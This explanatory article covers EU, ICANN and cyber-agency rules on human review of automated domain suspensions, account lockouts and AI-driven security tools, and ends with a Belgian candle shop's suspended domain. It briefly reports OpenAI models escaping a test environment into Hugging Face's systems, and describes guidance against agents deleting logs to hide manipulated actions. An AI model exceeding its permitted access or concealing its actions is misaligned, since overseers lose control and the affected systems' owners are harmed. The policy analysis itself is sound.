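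Article 12, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, gives a registrar's customers some access to a human employee, but that employee need not have the power to restore a domain.

#### Does a person have to read every complaint?

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to a platform, free of charge. According to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the platform must have qualified staff supervise its decisions on complaints and must not make those decisions solely by automated means.

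Verfassungsblog (2024), a site for legal scholarship, argues that this leaves room for staff to supervise the process without examining each complaint. A platform might then let software decide the easy complaints while staff check a sample. A recital, one of the explanatory notes that precede the DSA's articles, calls for complaint systems to be "subject to human review where automated means are used". A person can review a system without reviewing every decision it makes, so the supervisory reading is plausible even though the recital sounds stricter. Under that reading, the quality of the sample would be very important.

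Platforms must also temporarily stop processing reports from anyone who often submits manifestly unfounded ones. This rule could restrain a company whose software sends careless reports in bulk, but it doesn't apply to registrars or ordinary web hosts.

#### ICANN's rules for registrars

Registrars have separate duties under their contracts with ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. Since 5 April 2024, a registrar with "actionable evidence" of abuse has had to act promptly to stop or disrupt it. Abuse means phishing, malware, botnets, pharming (secretly redirecting visitors to a fake site) and spam that delivers any of these. The contracts cover generic endings such as .com but not country endings such as .io, so they did not govern the suspension of itch.io.

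Under ICANN's *Advisory* on the new rules, evidence is actionable when the registrar has enough readily available information to reasonably determine that someone is using the domain for abuse. A useful phishing report includes the page's full address and a screenshot showing which company the page imitates. A registrar can't simply ignore an incomplete report. The contract text that ICANN (2023) proposed requires registrars to take reasonable and prompt steps to investigate any report of abuse, and the advisory says they should consider relevant information within their reach, such as the customer's account and the reported page.

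Software could do all of this, and the advisory doesn't require a person to review the evidence or approve the action. But a registrar whose software suspended every reported domain without examining it would struggle to show that it had made a reasonable determination.

The registrar must also weigh the harm from the abuse against collateral damage. ICANN illustrates this with two invented cases:

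- A new customer registered a domain five days ago, and it shows only a fake bank log-in page. The registrar suspends the domain within two business days.
- A car-dealership company has owned its domain for three years and uses it for email and for its franchisees' sites. A phishing page appears on one franchisee's subdomain. The registrar leaves the domain running and, within three business days, tells the company to remove the page by a set date.

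These periods are only examples, because ICANN sets no fixed deadline. Both cases depend on the domain's age and the amount of real content, and classifiers such as COMAR already use similar signs. A registrar could therefore automate much of the distinction, provided it sent doubtful cases to a person.

Enforcement probably encourages registrars to suspend too many domains. ICANN can suspend or end the contract of a registrar that fails to correct a breach. When ICANN investigates, it asks why the registrar found the evidence insufficient, or what action the registrar took and whether that action was prompt and proportionate. It closes complaints without enough evidence of abuse. This process is better suited to catching a registrar that ignored phishing than one that suspended an innocent customer. The person who reports abuse must receive a confirmation, but the advisory does not describe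 any way for the domain's owner to appeal.

### Locking a person's account

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way.

An account lockout that runs without human involvement is a solely automated decision, and it may remain one if an analyst just clicks "approve" on every lockout within three seconds. The guidelines of Europe's data-protection authorities require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud.

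Dividing the decision between two companies may not avoid Article 22 either. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score was itself a decision if a lender drew strongly on it. Microsoft's risk rating could also count as a decision when a customer's policy blocks every high-risk account, though a court might treat a security rating differently.

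Most lockouts probably fall outside Article 22 because their effects are too small. Under the guidelines, this depends on how far a decision affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, and for how long. The author who regained access to Entra by resetting a password would have a weak case. A courier who loses two weeks' income, or someone who can't pay the rent because a bank has locked their account, would have a much stronger one.

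Even then, Article 22 allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. According to one of the GDPR's recitals, the law may authorise such decisions to ensure the security and reliability of a service. A bank could also argue that it can't safely provide an account unless it can lock out a thief at once.

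A company that relies on the contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. It can therefore lock the account first and provide the review afterwards. If none of the exceptions applies to a lockout with significant effects, a human must take a real part in the decision before it takes effect.

The DSA's rules on giving reasons and handling complaints can also cover account suspensions, but only when the provider acts because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. A lockout meant to protect a user whose password has leaked doesn't easily fit either ground.

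### Defending one's own network

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

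These duties cover much of what a reviewer needs to catch mistakes. They don't generally require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop with a working stop button could satisfy them. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure how many mistakes the overseers catch.

Most SOC software probably falls outside these rules. The high-risk list includes safety components used to run critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and critical digital infrastructure. But under one of the Act's recitals, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A model that ranks alerts at a power company would therefore not normally be high-risk, even though wrongly isolating a control-room computer could be dangerous. The exclusion would not cover a product that also closed a valve when the pressure rose too high.

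The exclusion also applies only to the infrastructure category. Software that monitors employees for signs of data theft could be high-risk under the employment category if their employer uses it to evaluate their behaviour.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

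#### What cyber agencies advise

Agencies from nine countries wrote or supported the 2025 guidance on SIEM and SOAR platforms, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA and partners publish SIEM and SOAR implementation guidance*. The guidance focuses on who should design the automation and doesn't list the actions that need approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that security staff choose which parts of a response to automate, developers check the effect on in-house software, and legal or compliance experts assess the regulatory consequences. It considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team.

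Agencies became more specific about human approval in 2026, when they issued guidance on AI agents. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also say that a person should approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Deleting logs should always require a person's approval, so that a manipulated agent cannot hide its actions.

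For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree. This is weak protection if the agents share a model and make the same mistakes. A majority vote did badly in the attack that Tsegai and colleagues replayed.

Later that month, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice on using AI for cyber defence. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* names Canadian, British and New Zealand agencies as co-authors. It recommends requiring approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and limiting autonomous actions to those that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. These recommendations can conflict, because isolating a laptop changes its state but can also be narrow, preapproved and reversible. The most workable reading is that people can approve the playbook in advance for ordinary laptops but must approve each shutdown of a critical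 server. This is close to the cost rule, which also accounts for how quickly the attacker is moving.

The same advice describes a SOC that gradually becomes confident that its software can suppress false positives. The example doesn't include checking the suppressed alerts, although the agencies elsewhere recommend continuous monitoring and warn about overreliance and "oversight fatigue". A SOC that followed only the example could become more confident without finding out whether the software had suppressed alerts about real threats.

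In July, the Australian Signals Directorate repeated its call for approval points, audits and reversible actions, after OpenAI's models went beyond their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on AI agents in August. DIGIT reports that the guidance distinguishes between human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop, where nobody reviews the agent's work. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight, technically enforced limits and a named person or group responsible for the agent. *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the NCSC's own plans for more automation, including autonomous remediation, in a roadmap for defending government networks and critical infrastructure. These plans are compatible with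 the guidance if the automatic actions stay narrow and reversible.

American guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is less settled. NIST took comments until January 2026 on a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which covers AI-enabled defence. The lawyers Farmer and Abutouq say in *Cyber AI Profiles* that the draft emphasises human oversight, and they suggest human-in-the-loop controls for AI-assisted tools. The 5 May agenda for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) still listed AI agents for discussion.

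### A small shop loses its domain

Suppose a sole trader in Belgium has sold candles from a .com domain for three years. An attacker breaks into the site through an outdated plugin and adds a fake bank log-in page. A scanning company's software sends the registrar a screenshot and the page's full address. Twenty minutes later, the registrar's software suspends the domain, and the shop's website and email stop working.

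ICANN's rules required the registrar to act, because it had actionable evidence, but they didn't require a person to review the report. Suspension was probably the wrong response, because the domain's age and the working shop suggest that somebody had hacked the site. Notifying the owner or the host would have followed the advisory more closely. The owner can complain to ICANN, but she is not a party to its contract with the registrar and probably can't use it to get her domain back.

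Her rights under the DSA depend on which company acted:

| Who acted | Must it give reasons? | Must qualified staff supervise complaints? |
|---|---|---|
| The registrar suspended the domain | No, unless it acted as her host | No |
| A web host took down the site | Yes | No |
| A large marketplace removed her shop | Yes | Yes |

Like every intermediary, the registrar must still apply its terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. She could argue that closing a whole shop over one page was disproportionate.

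The GDPR may give her a stronger claim to human review, because the decision was fully automated and several weeks without sales could affect her significantly. If the registrar relied on its contract with her, she could ask for a person to reconsider. The registrar might reply that its decision concerned a domain and not her personally. If she traded through a company, she might lose this claim, because companies have no rights under Article 22. The AI Act probably wouldn't help in either case, because detecting phishing sites is not on its high-risk list.

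Her fastest remedy is probably to delete the fake page, update the plugin and send proof to the registrar through the contact point that Article 12 requires. If nobody answers, she can complain to the national DSA regulator, but a small shop may not be able to stay offline for as long as that takes.
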